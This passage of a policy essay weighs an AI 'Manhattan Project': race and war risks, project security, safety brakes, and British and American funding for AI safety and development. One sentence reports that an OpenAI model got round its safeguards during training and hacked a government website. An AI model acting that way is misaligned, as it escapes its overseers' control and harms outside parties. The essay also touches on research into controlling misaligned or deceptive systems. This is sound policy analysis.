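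Rendall and colleagues describe how a race could lead to war even if nobody planned to attack. AI speeds up weapons and leaves leaders less time to think, so a state losing ground might let machines decide when to launch its nuclear missiles. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides may expect to win. They may also fear that a superintelligence could find submarines or stop incoming missiles, which would make nuclear deterrence useless. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat these methods. A government that expected the methods to work might still strike first in a crisis.

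The nuclear precedent shows what a country may face after winning a race, though it can't show how likely any of this is. The United States got the bomb first. Seventeen years later, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers.

### One project or several?

Supporters of a national project reply that the race is already happening among companies, and that one authority could at least slow it down. Barnett and Scher accept part of this. They oppose an American national project and want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. But they concede that a country with one central project could stop more easily, because fewer developers would have to agree. They rate the risks of four possible futures as follows:

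| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of two people who strongly prefer the last option. Even so, they think a national project would have one clear advantage over the present arrangement, since fewer criminals and terrorists would get hold of powerful models. They expect the project to be no better at keeping AI under control, and to carry a greater risk of war and tyranny.

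Barnett and Scher also list seven ways in which the project could fail. America could lose its lead, let dangerous capabilities spread, or get into a war. The AI could stop improving for lack of chips or ideas. The project could build a misaligned system, perhaps only because the work was rushed, or a superintelligence that couldn't overcome another country's nuclear deterrent. The project's leaders could also use the AI to seize power.

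If the project had an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each of these seven failures, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 21 per cent chance of avoiding all of them. This is only a rough guide, because the failures are connected. One of them, running out of chips, would also be a disappointment rather than a catastrophe.

Whether a single authority would slow down also depends on what it wants. In late 1944 the Manhattan Project had a single commander and had lost its original reason for hurrying, but it did not slow down. Competing companies may find it harder to stop than a government would, but a government that has told voters it is in a race for survival may not want to stop.

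### Guarding the secrets

Security is probably the best argument for a national project. In a year-long investigation, Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, staff at AI companies and former special forces operators. They conclude that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. One researcher told them that staff at his company joked about being "the leading Chinese AI lab". Harris and Harris think the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does, because American agencies do not spy on American companies.

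They describe a scenario in which an American company gets close to superintelligence and then loses its lead. China notices, steals what it needs, quietly sabotages the company's remaining work, and has its own developers finish the technology. If this is right, faster progress by American companies would also speed up China's. Bostrom made the same point about military research in 2011.

Many of the report's sources are anonymous, and the published version has whole passages blacked out, so outsiders cannot check the strongest claims. A national project might not solve the problem either. American data centres rely on Chinese parts, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Groves had far more control over his staff than any AI company has, but Soviet spies still worked at Los Alamos.

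In 2024 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, compared one Western AGI project with several. They were unsure whether a single project would be more secure, because it would be easier to guard but more attractive to attack. They also thought it might either speed up or slow down the race. They were much more confident that it would concentrate power.

Strict secrecy would also slow the research. Hahn and Strassmann published their discovery of fission, and physicists in several countries built on it within weeks. A secret AI project that began now could use all the research already published, but it would lose criticism from outside researchers. Alignment researchers need that criticism because they have no decisive test of their ideas.

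Secrecy can be dangerous in itself. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium solution in ways that could have started a chain reaction. Nobody had told them what the uranium was for or that water makes it more dangerous. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain, and he had to insist that the plant could not be safe unless its staff knew how the material behaved. An AI project that kept its staff equally ignorant might have nobody who could notice that two harmless-looking results were alarming together.

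### Who would control it?

In August 1945 President Truman said that Americans should be "trustees of this new force". The Irish scientist J. D. Bernal, a member of the British Communist Party, replied in The Nation that the atomic bomb should belong to all humanity (*This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, The Nation). The magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, wanted a powerful international body to take charge of it. Neither got their way, and the American monopoly lasted until the first Soviet test in 1949.

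A monopoly on superintelligence might last much longer. Harris and Harris, who hope for a "possibly permanent" American advantage, say that the usual checks and balances were not designed for so much power. They want a plan for sharing the system's benefits with ordinary Americans, and a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no person or group could use the system unchecked. The nuclear model is only partly reassuring, because an American president can order a launch alone.

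Rebecca Gibbons, a scholar of nuclear politics, writes in War on the Rocks that the heads of AI companies answer mainly to investors. She thinks this is worse in one respect than government control, because voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. This is a good argument for public control of the most dangerous decisions, but a weaker one for giving the government the only powerful AI. Impeachment takes time and depends on officials who can resist, and if an army of AI agents obeyed one office, there would be no officers to refuse an order.

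Gibbons also recounts that Anthropic lost its Department of Defense contract after objecting to some uses of its models in autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which the courts found unlawful. As a private company, Anthropic could refuse and sue, which would be much harder for a laboratory that belonged to the department.

### Building in brakes

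Some people have tried to design a centralised project that could stop. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features for a project run by the US government, without taking a position on whether it should run one.

The most important safeguard is probably a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to forbid the training of a new model. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. At fixed points, work would stop unless the project showed that it was safe to continue. Auditors would check how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe.

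Another feature is a system for getting bad news to the top. Staff would report at regular intervals, after every set increase in compute, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Hastings-Woodhouse bases this on a system for urgent intelligence that American agencies introduced in 1959, which cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A worried scientist could also raise a formal objection and stay anonymous by having someone else argue it for her. Such a channel would have made it harder for Groves to hold back Szilard's petition.

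The remaining three features deal with diplomacy and automation. One office would follow rivals' progress and prepare for crises such as stolen model weights or an attempted seizure of power. Another group would develop ways to verify an international agreement, for example with controls inside AI chips. The board would also limit how much authority AI systems had over the research.

These measures would make a national project safer, but most of them depend on leaders who are willing to lose the race. A board that halted the work while China seemed to be catching up would face enormous pressure to resume it, and Congress could revoke the board's authority. The group working on verification is valuable because a board could more easily persuade its government to stop if each country could confirm that the other had stopped.

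### Can a safety programme avoid this?

Most of these objections are about building AGI, and a programme that only studied safety would avoid some of them. It might even make the race less dangerous without making it less intense. If it published methods that halved how much the same precautions slow developers down, the effect in the 2013 model would be the same as doubling µ, because capability would count for twice as much relative to cutting corners. For two teams with e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to zero if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. It falls from 67 to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and from 67 to 42 per cent if both capabilities are public.

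This benefit depends on sharing the methods, including with China. A Congress that had funded the research because it feared China might refuse to share them, particularly if a method also made models more useful.

Rivals might sabotage a safety programme if they mistook it for an attempt to build the technology. A secure government data centre full of advanced chips looks the same from a satellite whatever the researchers inside are doing. Rivals would be more likely to believe the programme was for safety research if foreign scientists worked there or inspectors could visit, but either arrangement would make it harder to protect any frontier models on the site.

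A government could also change the definition of safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that evaluations of AI for military and security use are heading for a race to the bottom, which could leave armed forces relying on unsafe systems. A defence ministry in a hurry to use a model might ask a safety programme to approve it and treat any objection as a delay. Putting the programme under a civilian agency, as Hammond suggests, would help, though the Atomic Energy Commission was also civilian and spent much of its time making nuclear weapons.

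The simplest protection is to limit what the programme may build. A law could bar it from training any model more capable than the best commercial one. That would rule out Hammond's early-warning experiments, where the temptation to use the model would be greatest. It would still allow the large transparent model that no company wants to pay for.

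## What have governments funded so far?

No government has publicly started a crash programme to make AI safe. Britain runs a government laboratory that tests AI models and also gives grants to academics. The United States has promised far more money to the Genesis Mission, which the White House likened to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up science with AI.

### Britain's government laboratory

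The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models before and after companies release them. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. Its annual budget is about five times the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy granted to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2018. It has also found hiring much easier than the Future of Humanity Institute did.

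Several of its leaders came from universities and AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, was the young academic who said in about 2018 that her group had no firm recommendations on near-term AI policy. She later led OpenAI's governance team, and now also advises the prime minister on AI. The small academic groups may have helped governments more by training people like her than by their recommendations at the time.

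The institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, and its staff wrote the paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues on why alignment research is hard to automate. Its researchers study alignment and whether people can control a misaligned system, but also cyber attacks and AI's influence on people's opinions, so only part of the £66 million pays for work on existential risk. Ministers can change how the money is divided. They founded the body as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, in what DSIT (2025) called a reset.

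In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how long the money is meant to last. If the institute spends it over three years, its annual budget will rise by about 60 per cent, to £106 million. It is already the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models, according to Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026).

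The promise followed two security incidents involving AI. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October while they fixed critical flaws that AI models had found in the programming language PHP. A month earlier, the public had learned that an OpenAI model had got round its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. Such incidents make it easier to secure funding, but they may also draw the money towards cyber security, where the damage is easiest to see.

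### Grants for alignment

The institute's Alignment Project is the clearest case of a state paying academics to work on the problem. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million (about $20 million). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's main funder, spent on technical alignment projects in 2024. But the British figure included money from charities and companies, and the project would spend it over more than one year.

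By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, and the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards. The institute had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. About one applicant in 13 succeeded, compared with about one in five at the US National Science Foundation.

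More money would have paid for more projects, but even funding every application would not have cost billions. At the average award of £450,000, the 101 shortlisted proposals would have cost about £45 million, and all 800 applications about £360 million. Larger grants might have attracted more ambitious proposals, because applicants fit their requests to the scheme's usual limit of £1 million.

The winners are varied, in line with Nick Bostrom's view that funders should let many approaches develop. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims.

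Two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. Among other topics, they are studying how designers can influence an AI system's behaviour by making it forget things, which no employer can do to staff.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a way of training models whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Present methods make it hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach. If theirs works at a useful scale, developers might be able to steer training away from simple misaligned solutions and towards more complex aligned ones.

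### What an academic gets, and on what terms

Grants in the first round ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Researchers could also get cloud computing, credits for using companies' models, and regular advice from someone on the institute's alignment team. Private investors offered venture capital to anyone with a commercial product in mind.

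The computing is useful but modest. DIGIT puts the cloud credits at up to £5 million. At an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour per advanced chip, the full amount would run about 300 chips for a year. Split equally among 60 projects, that is five chips each, and a typical academic already has about four. The advice may be more valuable, because the institute's staff have tested models that the public has not seen and can tell outside researchers which problems are still worth working on.

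The institute's smaller Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security and safety, shows how such a grant works in practice. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* sets out the steps:

- The researcher sends a short expression of interest, and the institute draws up a shortlist within two to four weeks.
- A member of the institute's staff spends about two weeks helping the applicant to complete a full proposal.
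- The institute decides within another four weeks, and holds a first meeting within two weeks of signing the agreement.
- It then pays monthly in arrears, as long as the researcher reports on agreed milestones and attends progress meetings.

An applicant can therefore get a decision in about ten weeks, which is fast for a government. A university's administration can still cause delays after the award, as it did at Bostrom's institute.

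Payment in arrears is easier for a large university, which can cover salaries for a month or two, than for a new non-profit with no savings, although the institute will sometimes pay in advance. Milestones suit experiments better than philosophy. With milestones, a researcher who discovers after six months that she chose the wrong question will find it harder to change course than she would under the grants Bostrom suggested, which have no set task. But the Challenge Fund also asks for research that would not happen without the grant, which is close to Bostrom's advice that funders look for neglected problems.

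The Alignment Project's main weakness as a source of academic funding is that it is unreliable. In February the institute said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August the project was closed to applications and "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A professor needs more certain funding to take on a doctoral student for three or four years.

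It is too early to judge the first round by its results. A team could finish a quick experiment within months, but finding out whether a new theory of incentives for AI is useful may take years.

Britain also has a more directed scheme, Safeguarded AI, which funds research into mathematical guarantees that a system is safe. ARIA, a public agency for high-risk research, announced £59 million for it in 2024. It has more than twice the funding of the Alignment Project and covers a much narrower set of ideas. It has a technical goal, like a crash programme, but its budget is closer to that of an ordinary research programme.

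### A laboratory for biology

Britain announced the AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026 and will give it £100 million of public money ($134 million, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*). Its scientists will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Terrorists or careless researchers might use AI to create a dangerous virus. Better defences would make that kind of catastrophe less likely, but they would not help to align a superintelligence.

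The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation outside the civil service. *Great Britain*, the St Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the government's description, lists the companies' contributions. OpenAI promises £100 million in computing and credits for its models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will collaborate on research.

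If the companies give all they have promised, they will supply two-thirds of the lab's £300 million. That share slightly overstates their contribution, because OpenAI presumably spends much less than £100 million to provide credits it values at that amount. Credits also tie the scientists to one company's models, which cash would not.

The same budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit's work is more closely related to the fear of losing control of AI, although it will deal with incidents after they start. The Laboratory for AI Security Research works mainly on cyber threats to Britain and its allies. It began in 2024 with £8.22 million, according to TechRadar's *UK invites allies to combat the ‘new AI arms race’*.

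All these sums are small compared with Britain's overall spending on AI. DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* describes a four-year, £1.6 billion plan by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of science. That is about £400 million a year, roughly 15 times the entire first round of the Alignment Project.

### Canada, Europe and the American safety institute

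Other governments have set up safety bodies, most of them smaller than Britain's. Canada founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute and its Australian counterpart help pay for Britain's Alignment Project. American researchers can apply to it too, so a country gets some benefit from another's spending.

The United States has an AI testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, dropping the word "safety" a few months after Britain did the same.

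The European Union relies more on law. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for the most capable general-purpose models and can require developers to hand over information. The British institute has more researchers working on frontier risks but must ask companies for access. Neither is a crash programme. A country that wanted to understand the models well would need both the researchers and the legal power to obtain information from developers.

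### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, runs it. The mission's goals include doubling the productivity of American research and development. It gives scientists data, supercomputers and AI tools through a shared platform.

In July 2026 the US president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to AI research. Officials had chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). At the October exchange rate, $5 billion is almost 140 times the £27 million for the Alignment Project.

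Much of the $5 billion that the US has pledged for AI in scientific research is not new money. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that it will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other existing agencies, while overall federal spending on science is due to fall in 2027. Some scientists will gain and others will lose, and some will probably relabel existing work as AI research to qualify.

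The department has since awarded $159 million for the second phase of Genesis projects and $96 million to early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Companies have promised $2.5 billion, mostly as computing power and access to their models. About 70 organisations had joined the mission's consortium by late November, up from 40 in July, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

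Congress has been less generous. The White House asked for $1.2 billion in 2027 for the department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers rejected the request. On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a draft energy bill that would allow about $468 million for Genesis work in three of the department's offices, 39 per cent of what the White House requested for one. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy &amp; Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* reports that the draft would give the whole department $54.2 billion, so the Genesis money is less than 1 per cent of the total.

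By late November the two chambers had not agreed on a final bill. The department was working at 2026 spending levels under a temporary law due to expire on 11 December. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that he had "no bigger priority" than Congress.

Hardly any of this funding appears to be for AI safety. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* describes projects on chronic disease, the electricity grid, transport infrastructure, critical minerals and computer chips, but none on alignment. Another project will use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for nuclear weapons. A few of the 278 projects will probably make AI more reliable as a by-product, because scientists can't use a model that invents results, but that is different from studying whether a much more capable model would follow anyone's instructions.

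In practice, Genesis resembles a very large grant scheme attached to a group of government laboratories. It has a director and a shared platform, but its projects have many separate aims, and Gil calls it a decade-long endeavour. Part of its purpose is to accelerate AI, but it is not a crash programme to build AGI.

A Pentagon budget request comes closer to funding what a development programme would need. It includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is within the range of estimates for the whole Manhattan Project in today's money. The administration wants Congress to approve the request through a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, a strategy House appropriators called "risky and uncoordinated". Data centres of this size could run ordinary military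 software or train frontier models, so the request doesn't prove that the Pentagon plans to build AGI, but having the data centres would make such a plan much easier to adopt later.

### The sums side by side

The amounts below cover different periods, and some are only promises or requests, so they should not be added together.

| Programme | Money | Main purpose | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
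| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised | Testing frontier models and studying their risks | Government laboratory |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Alignment research | Academic grant scheme |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mathematical guarantees of safety | Grant scheme with a technical goal |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million, plus up to £200 million in company credits and support | Detecting and treating disease | Independent research laboratory |
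| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Responding to rogue AI agents | Emergency response unit |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Research on AI safety | Government research programme |
| US Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion from agencies and $2.5 billion from industry | Using AI to speed up science | Large grant scheme and government laboratories |
| Genesis funding for 2027 | $1.2 billion requested, about $468 million in the Senate draft | The same | The same |
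| US military AI infrastructure | $46 billion requested | Government-owned computing | Possible basis for a development programme |

### Does state-funded academic work combine the best of both?

The Alignment Project combines some of the strengths of small institutes and large government programmes. Researchers propose their own questions, as they did at Oxford, and the government provides computing, expert advice and a selection process that doesn't depend on one wealthy donor's preferences. The project also reaches economists and physicists who would not have joined a philosophy department. For theory and for experiments on small AI models, this probably works better than a lone institute or a central laboratory.

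But the project can't pay for the large transparent model that Samuel Hammond calls for, or give researchers a legal right to inspect a company's systems. And 60 teams with a few years' funding each may struggle to keep their best people when the grants end.

The project's independence from AI companies is a more awkward problem. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million, which is 21 per cent of the total and almost half of the £12 million added in February. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic also back it. The AI Security Institute lists the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, among the project's advisers.

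It is reasonable to take the money, because AI companies create the risk and ought to help pay for research on it, and because an expert board chooses the projects. The grant to LawZero is some evidence that the companies have not kept out their critics, since Bengio's group wants to build AI with much less agency than the agents OpenAI sells. But the companies can influence research without vetoing projects, because a researcher who hopes for another grant, a job or early access to a model has reasons to choose a question that they won't mind.

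The government could easily afford to replace OpenAI's contribution, which is about 8 per cent of what the AI Security Institute receives in a year and less than 5 per cent of the extra £120 million. If ministers think the companies should still pay, they could raise the money through a tax, which would not make the companies backers.

The institute itself would be harder to make independent of the companies. It tests unreleased models because developers let it, and a developer that disliked a report could become less helpful. Many people who understand the models have worked for the companies or may later. Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's adviser on AI, now leads international affairs at Anthropic and publicly praised the new biosecurity lab that Anthropic supports. A law could guarantee the institute's access to models, and longer waiting periods between jobs would help with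 conflicts of interest, though they would also make recruiting harder.

Academics who take public money also need protection from the government. Kovac reports on a proposed American rule that would let political appointees, instead of other scientists, choose which research proposals to fund. Thousands of scientists have objected. Kratsios replies that too few grants go to groundbreaking ideas, which is a fair complaint about peer review. But a researcher studying whether a government's AI programme is dangerous would be unwise to depend on that government's appointees for funding.

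The Alignment Project is funded by British, Canadian and Australian public bodies as well as charities, so a change of minister in one country need not end the research everywhere. But it lacks a long-term funding commitment. One possible model is UKRI's funding for two new academic laboratories for general AI research, which will share up to £60 million. Each gets about £8 million initially, and the rest depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. Similar funding for two or three alignment laboratories would let professors hire staff for several years and buy equipment, while the government could still stop paying for a laboratory that was making no progress.

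## Could a government carry out a programme of that size now?

The United States is the obvious country to consider, because it ran the Manhattan Project and most of the leading AI developers are American. It could afford either a development programme or a safety programme. The main obstacle to a development programme would be the government's lack of control over the companies that own the chips and employ the researchers. A safety programme could buy most of the computing it needed, but it would struggle to find enough experienced researchers. Training more might take longer than the companies take to build the systems the programme hoped to make safe.

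### Money

In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of US GDP. The same share of current GDP, about $32 trillion, would be $128 billion. Chessen and Martell earlier put the figure at $100 billion in Lawfare, and Berg and Ho (2025) put it at $122 billion in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. Berg and Ho also consider a budget twice as large, based on total US spending on NASA at the height of the Apollo programme.

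Private companies now spend much more than that. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

| Annual spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb project's peak share, applied to present GDP | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA's peak share, applied to present GDP | $256 billion | 0.8% |
| Four companies' planned investment in 2026 | $725 billion | 2.3% |
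| A safety programme with 5,000 researchers (illustration) | $10 billion | 0.03% |

In 1943 the US government had no such competitors, because there was no private market for plutonium or highly enriched uranium. General Groves largely set the pace of the field by deciding what to build. The director of a $128 billion AI programme would have less to spend than those four companies' average of $181 billion. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the companies' lead, because their data centres also run ordinary cloud services, while a government could devote its whole budget to one model. Even so, a state that wanted to build AGI first would probably have to pool the companies' computing, because if it only bought its own, it would be one more large customer competing for the same chips.

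A safety programme doesn't have to outspend anyone. The example in the table assumes 5,000 researchers at an average of $1 million each, plus $5 billion a year for computing, which comes to $10 billion. A 1.4 per cent levy on the four companies' investment would cover this. Congress may be open to such a levy, since National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that senior Democrats on the tax-writing committees have named AI and data centres as priorities for taxation. But it would still be a large request, because $10 billion is more than 20 times what the Senate's draft energy bill would give the Genesis Mission.

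### Compute and power

Berg and Ho estimated that the United States could train an AI model using about 2 × 10²⁹ operations (individual calculations) by the end of 2027 if the government started a national project, pooled private computing and spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo had. That is roughly 10,000 times as many operations as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and 500 times as many as the largest known training run when they wrote, in July 2025.

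One of their two calculations starts from a budget:

- The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 per cent of it on hardware.
- Each dollar buys chips that can perform 22 billion operations a second, and this improves by 30 per cent a year.
- The chips run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, using less precise numbers that double the speed.

This gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Spending the bomb project's share of GDP would buy half as many, 6 × 10²⁸. The other calculation starts from Nvidia's sales and assumes the project takes over most American AI hardware. By 2027 the project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, the chip many AI companies were using when the calculation was made. Over 100 days these could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

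A single site with that many chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than the 5.7 gigawatts that New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could manage this, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027.

The estimate was of what was physically possible, not a prediction that anyone would do it. It assumed ample money and political support, and left out how buying so many chips would affect their price. A war over Taiwan could give a government a reason to start the project and also cut off its supply of advanced chips. Engineers normally do many smaller training runs before a very large one, which takes time even if they already have the chips.

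Companies have since supplied the money without a national project. The $725 billion is about three times the annual budget that Berg and Ho assumed, though not all of it goes on AI chips. But nobody has pooled the computing, and no single site is close to the 7.4 gigawatts they described. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 0.95 gigawatts. A government that started now would be very unlikely to build the remaining capacity by the end of 2027.

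The programme would also face local opposition. In November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The federal government has an advantage over companies here because it can build on its own land. In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. The government would still have to compete with private developers for turbines and power lines.

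Pooling existing computing would be faster than building more. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give one project four or five times as much computing as the largest company had, and bring the next scale of model forward by about a year. Pooling need not shut down the services people use. In an opinion article for Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute quotes an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40 per cent of their computing to run models for customers.

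A safety programme could do a lot with far fewer chips. At Berg and Ho's 2025 prices, $5 billion would pay for a training run of about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, 1.5 times the size of the biggest known run of mid-2025. That should be enough for the large transparent model that Samuel Hammond wanted. Access to companies' secret models would still depend on the law or the companies' goodwill.

### People

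Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical research. His estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 technical researchers. He mainly counted people at organisations that specialise in AI safety or have a team for it, so he probably missed many academics who write an occasional safety paper.

A programme with 5,000 technical researchers would need more than eight times as many people as the whole technical field had in 2025. At the growth rate of the previous three years, the field would reach that size in about 2034. Money could speed this up, and some capable people are clearly available. Britain's Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applications in its first round, including 41 that its staff had thought good enough to shortlist.

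However, newcomers need supervisors. Suppose that half of the 600 technical researchers join the programme, that each can train three newcomers at a time, and that training takes two years. The programme starts with 1,200 people, 300 researchers and 900 newcomers. If all of them take on three more newcomers each after two years, it grows to 4,800 people, but three-quarters are beginners. These numbers are invented, and some machine-learning researchers would need much less than two years of training. But a government would have trouble avoiding a programme made up mostly of beginners, because there are too few experienced safety researchers to hire.

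A development programme could more easily recruit people with the right experience. Companies already employ thousands of engineers who know how to train frontier models, so the government would need to persuade them to join rather than teach them the skills.

Pay is an obstacle for both programmes. The main federal salary scale stops just below $200,000, while the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff for much less than that, which suggests that many safety researchers will accept lower pay for public work. The United States could also hire through contractors, as Los Alamos always has. The University of California ran the laboratory during the war, and the laboratory's scientists are not on the civil-service scale. Paying each of the 600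 technical researchers $1 million a year would cost $600 million, or 6 per cent of the illustrative $10 billion programme. Congress would have to accept some researchers earning more than the president's $400,000 salary.

Many of the people a development programme needs may not want to join a race. Thayer says that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in 2026 urging the industry to "pace the frontier". Some of them might welcome a safety programme, but they are unlikely to join one meant to reach superintelligence before China. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its staff protested. Recruiting was easier for the Manhattan Project because its scientists were at war with Hitler. The Army could also assign soldiers with technical training to the project's laboratories, but the United States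 has had no draft since 1973.

Secrecy would further reduce the number of researchers the programme could hire. An American security clearance normally requires citizenship, and a top-secret one often takes more than six months. Among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38 per cent had taken their first degrees in China and 37 per cent in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Some of those from China have since become citizens, but a development programme meant to keep secrets from China might still refuse many of them. The Manhattan Project accepted refugees and a British team, who included some of its best physicists as well as Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union.

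A safety programme could do most of its work in the open and require clearances only for people who handle secret models or study dangerous weapons. That would also suit academics who need to publish, but the shortage of supervisors would remain.

### Law

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most useful existing law for a development programme. It allows the president to make companies accept orders that serve national defence, which the Act defines broadly, and fill them first. The government could use it to get chips, turbines or data-centre time ahead of other customers. Groves had a similar advantage, since the bomb project's top priority rating put its orders ahead of other war work. The Act also allows the government to lend money to suppliers or promise to buy their products. Berg and Ho note that officials invoked the Act more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic.

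The Act lets the government have its orders filled first, but doesn't give it ownership of the suppliers. The government must pay for what it orders, and it can't make researchers stay in their jobs. The Act's general power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, although Berg and Ho suggest that the government could requisition power supplies. Most of the Act's remaining provisions expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

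Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a demand to change a product. During its dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the Act to get the company's models on its own terms. It chose instead to label the company a "supply chain risk". An order for computing time looks much more likely to survive a court challenge than an order to retrain a model or hand over its weights.

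A president who tried to seize the companies without a new law would probably lose in court. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled two months later that he had no authority to do so. Congress could grant that authority, but the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. The data centres and equipment that four companies planned to pay for in 2026 alone would cost more than five times the $128 billion budget.

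Presidents can sometimes get what they want without using any law. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia in November 2026 after a scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed its directors. Companies that depend on the federal government for export licences and contracts might give a national project considerable help if the president asked. But persuading a board to reinstate its chief executive is much easier than persuading it to give up control of the company's main product.

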